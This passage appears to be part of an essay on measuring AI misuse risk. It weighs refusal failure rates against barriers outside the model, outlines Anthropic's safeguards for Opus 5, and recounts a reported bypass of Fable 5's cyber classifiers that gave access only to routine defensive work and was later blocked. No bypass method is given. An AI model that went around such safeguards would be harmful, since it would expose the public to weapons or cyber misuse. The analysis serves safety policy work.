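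Most people who got good instructions from the model would not carry out an attack, because they would still need materials, skill and luck. If one in 1,000 succeeded, the model's tolerable failure rate would rise to 0.1%. Barriers outside the model can therefore matter more than any likely improvement in its refusals. But nobody knows that fraction well, and a more capable model may raise it by helping with the difficult steps. Average yearly loss is also a poor measure of irreversible harm.

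Anthropic's safeguards follow this logic to some extent. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Its protections include classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and plans to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. With these in place, Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible".

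For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. With a wide margin, some bypasses also do little damage. When someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that it gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the method. A count of successful attacks would include this bypass on equal terms with one that helped someone build a weapon.
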